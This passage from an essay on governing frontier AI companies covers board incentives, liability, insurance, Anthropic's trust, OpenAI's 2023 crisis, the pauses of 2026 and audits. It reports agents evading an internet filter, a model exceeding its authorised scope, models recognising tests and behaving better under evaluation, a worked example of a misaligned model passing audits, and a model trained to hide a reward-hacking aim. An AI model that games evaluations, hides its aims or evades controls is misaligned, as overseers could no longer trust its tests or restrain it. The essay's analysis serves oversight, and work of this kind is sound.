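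The Illinois law also gives directors more information. Large developers must let staff report concerns anonymously and must send officers and directors quarterly summaries of these reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A director who received such a warning could hardly claim ignorance later, although the Boeing ruling shows that knowledge alone is not enough for liability. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under it.

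Two companies have also promised closer inspection. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry pace its progress and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this. The promises are voluntary, and their value depends on what the evaluators may see and whether they may publish it.

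### Shareholders can lose only what they own

Directors who have all this information may still favour a dangerous release, because shareholders bear only a small part of the possible loss. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would gain $50 billion from releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, about a year of world output. Society's expected loss is 1 per cent of that harm, or $1 trillion, which is 20 times the company's gain. The shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is 1 per cent of its value, or $10 billion. On average, the release leaves them about $40 billion better off.

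The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, counting the $50 billion as the only benefit.

| Chance of catastrophe | Shareholders' expected loss | Society's expected loss | Better for shareholders | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | Release | Release |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $100 billion | Release | Hold back |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 trillion | Release | Hold back |
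| 6% | $60 billion | $6 trillion | Hold back | Hold back |

Shareholders and society would favour the same decision when the risk is below 0.05 per cent or above about 5 per cent. In between, a board that served only its shareholders would release a model that society should want it to hold back. Customers would benefit too, which raises the risk society should accept. If they gained another $450 billion, society would break even at a risk of 0.5 per cent, still about a tenth of the risk at which shareholders break even.

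A pension fund that owns shares in every large company would lose most of its other investments in a $100 trillion disaster, so it has a financial reason to vote for caution. But the fund would have little influence at Anthropic, because the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters.

The founders have lives and families to lose as well. Each has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR, so a release that raised the company's value by 5 per cent, as in the example, would add about $1 billion to each stake. Many people that rich would refuse another billion if it came with a 1 per cent chance of dying. But competition weakens this restraint. A founder who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month may think that holding back would cost the company the $50 billion gain and make nobody much safer.

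### Insurance and punitive damages

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance. Suppose the invented company must insure itself for $500 billion. A fair premium for a 1 per cent risk is $5 billion, which brings the shareholders' expected cost to $15 billion, still far below their gain. But an insurer could offer a discount for good controls. If live monitoring cut the risk to 0.2 per cent, the fair premium would fall to $1 billion, saving the company $4 billion in premiums.

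Insurers would have to know the risk to price it, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes to work from. Some have asked to exclude AI liabilities altogether. Even if insurers could price the risk, none could pay for $100 trillion in harm. The United States faced a smaller version of this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits their total liability, which leaves the public exposed to the largest losses.

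Punitive damages are a way to charge AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts should add damages for the much greater harm that the developer risked. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from releasing a system puts society's expected loss at $1 trillion, and the release has a 50 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident through the same fault. To make the company bear the expected loss, a court would have to charge it $2 trillion for the accident. The company could not pay that much, but a 50 per cent chance of losing the business would be enough to stop the release.

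Punitive damages work much less well if the model hides its fault. Suppose the chance of an accident that reveals the fault is only 2 per cent. Even if the court took the entire company, the shareholders would lose an average of $20 billion from accidents and $10 billion from catastrophe, so a release that gains them $50 billion would still be profitable. Punitive damages depend on warnings from such accidents, and a misaligned model that behaves well until it can succeed would give very few.

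American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards could lawfully reach ten times the compensation. Under that limit, the $1 billion accident would cost the company about $10 billion in all. With a 50 per cent chance of an accident, the average cost would be about $5 billion, too little to change the decision. A judge would also have to quantify a catastrophe that did not occur.

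### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Some developers have tried to give the final decision to people with no financial stake. OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit organisation and had no duty to make money for investors. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Board Agenda reported. Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that safety was apparently part of the reason.

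About 700 of the 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* adds that Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares campaigned for Altman's return. He returned within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal power to remove him, but most of the company's value came from its staff, who could leave.

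Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians of this kind can do too much as well as too little. Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors announced in 2021 that its Israeli licence would not be renewed. Its owner, Unilever, overrode them and let the licensee keep selling there permanently. At OpenAI, several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors, and Fried and Reiter suspect the company became less safe. Their conclusion is based on only these two failures, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had not acted.

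OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated mission. Its non-profit foundation appoints the directors, and the foundation's safety committee can block any action related to safety and security. The company's directors must disregard investors' interests on such questions. The committee may find its power hard to use, because all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If it blocked a release, it would mostly be overruling colleagues, and possibly its own members. Staff could also respond by threatening to leave again.

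### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees vote a special share that pays them nothing, so they have no financial stake in the company's value. They can dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, only through the directors they choose (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* shows that the trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself, though it is usually said to appoint four. Other shareholders, dominated by the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control must agree to that director's appointment or removal. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on this committee.

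Suppose the board is divided over whether to delay a model for two months of extra tests. The trust's three directors want the delay, but the other three and the seventh director want to release the model. The trustees can replace their own three directors but would still lose the vote. To replace the seventh, they need the consent of a committee that may also want to release the model.

The founders could also abolish the trust if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders approved. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a fight over an important safety decision, founders and employees might together neutralise the trust. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, so a long delay could be expensive for them.

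The threat to the trust used to come from outside investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, which let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter called this a "kill switch" and expected it to discourage the trustees from overreaching. The newer rule protects the trust from impatient investors as long as one founder wants to keep the trust.

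Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. That would guarantee a committee to receive reports of problems, but the same people could still outvote it.

### The pauses of 2026

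Developers have held models back, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted access to Claude Mythos because it was so good at finding security flaws. Gadinis told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders had helped delay the release for several months, when they felt ahead of their competitors. Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, went on general sale in June.

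The lead over competitors matters because in February 2026, two months before the Mythos restriction, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the people meant to guard its mission took part in weakening the pledge.

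On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei made a broader promise that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. He had just raised $81.3 billion from investors who may test that promise.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent evaded a filter on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is unclear whether managers, the board or the foundation's safety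 committee made these decisions. It is also unclear who at Anthropic decided in August to halt outside hacking tests and pause its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Most of these pauses followed an incident, so they show that companies can react to a failure. The shelved release is better evidence for the hopeful case, because OpenAI gave up the product after its own tests went badly, before customers could use it. All of the pauses still depended on the company's willingness, and a board that can stop training for two weeks also decides whether that is long enough.

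### What an auditor can find out

A board needs to know whether a model is misaligned before deciding to stop it. Tests give weaker evidence of this if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them to identify the tests. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. The human participants did so 92 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Developers have since released far more capable models.

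A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

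A hypothetical example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can mislead an auditor. Suppose a misaligned model attacks an outside system in 1 per cent of the runs it believes are real, and never in runs it recognises as tests. The auditor runs 1,000 tests. If the model recognises 90 per cent of them, it believes the other 100 are real, and has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing the audit without attacking. If it recognises 99 per cent, it believes only ten are real, and its chance of passing rises to about 90 per cent. In a million real runs, the same model would attack about 10,000 times.

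Auditors do better if they can examine more than the model's behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of getting high scores from the software that graded its answers, including by exploiting the software's errors. They then asked four teams to investigate the model. The three teams that could study its inner workings and training data discovered the aim. The fourth could only question the model as a customer would, and failed. The teams knew there was something to find, and an aim that researchers hadn't planted might be harder to recognise. Still, the experiment is a good argument for embedded evaluators with full access, and against audits in which evaluators can only question the model.

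An auditor can also check whether the controls would hold if the model were misaligned, which can be useful even if nobody knows whether it is. For example, they could instruct a model to escape from its test environment and see whether the monitors raise an alarm. The result becomes less reassuring when the next model is better at escaping than the one the auditor used.

The Illinois audits are closer to this second kind of check, since they concern internal controls and compliance. A company with a misaligned model could pass one if it had followed all its procedures but they were inadequate. Still, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute failed at fairly basic things in 2026, and auditors are good at finding such failures.

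### Harm that nobody can repair

Courts and incident investigations mostly act after someone has been harmed, so they are poorly suited to preventing the irreparable loss that Russell and Bengio fear. The fact that liability has made cars or medicines safer does little to answer their concern.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that smaller failures should come first and give these institutions time to learn, while resilience limits the damage.

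The events of 2026 partly support them. OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare break-in, but when another agent evaded a filter on 20 September, the company stopped the training run and reported the incident within days. It had clearly become better at looking for such incidents. However, it had also announced stronger controls in August, and an agent got around one of them a month later. These agents were also not trying very hard to hide from people, and companies would learn from incidents much more slowly if a model were.

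Annual audits and quarterly board meetings may also be too slow for the technology. NPR reports that METR assessed in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company's own AI tools were helping its researchers. If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, an auditor who returns after a year will find models that can handle tasks eight times as long. If it doubles every two months, the tasks will be 64 times as long, and last year's report will be of little use for judging the new models. This is another reason to prefer evaluators who stay on site.

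### Companies as misaligned optimisers

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask companies to control misaligned machines, because companies are misaligned too. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, takes up the novelist Charlie Stross's remark that corporations are "slow AIs". They are told to increase profits and shareholder value, much as the machine in Bostrom's thought experiment is told to make paper clips. Purdue Pharma, for example, marketed the painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive and persuaded regulators to weaken the warnings. Directors and executives are supposed to prevent such conduct, but they are paid partly in shares, so O'Reilly argues that they have the same "reward function" as the company they oversee.

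The invented company above behaves this way, because its board does best for shareholders by accepting a risk that is terrible for everyone else. The comparison also shows why Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial interest in the outcome.

But a company is made of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. They do not always use this power in favour of caution. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used it to bring back the chief executive whom a safety-minded board had removed. Companies also act slowly enough for legislatures to respond, but a very capable AI system may not. O'Reilly proposes fairly conventional remedies. He wants governments to register powerful models and require regular disclosures and audits, with rules similar to those for company accounts.

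### Tallarita's case for government control

Tallarita went further in a Harvard Business Review article shortly after the OpenAI crisis, concluding that even the most creative corporate governance cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks in the long run. Jotwell sets out the reasoning. A company that binds itself too tightly to its mission will struggle to raise money, because investors prefer a rival that might make a profit. If it does raise money, investors can hire away its staff and use their knowledge without the restrictions. A company with looser rules will gradually give way to the profit motive, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

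Tallarita's most fundamental point is that company law relies on a kind of control that directors may not have over AI. No contract can cover every event, so company law gives somebody the right to decide when something unexpected happens. This works for a factory, because whoever has the right to close it can do so. But if an AI system has become uncontrollable, even a unanimous vote by the directors won't switch it off.

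That is true only after control is lost. Before then, directors can still refuse to train the model, keep it off the internet or delay its release, and the pauses of 2026 show that companies sometimes do. Tallarita accepts that good governance can help during a transition. He suggests making safety profitable where possible and choosing directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology.

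For the longer term he wants legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. A model is harder to control than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone who obtains the model's file can copy it. The data centres that train the largest models are easier to find, so a government could begin by licensing those. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that licences leave a few companies with too much power. The licensing authority would also have as much trouble as any auditor in recognising a misaligned model. Unlike a board, though, it would have no shareholders who stood to lose $50 billion if it refused permission, and it could apply the same refusal to competitors.
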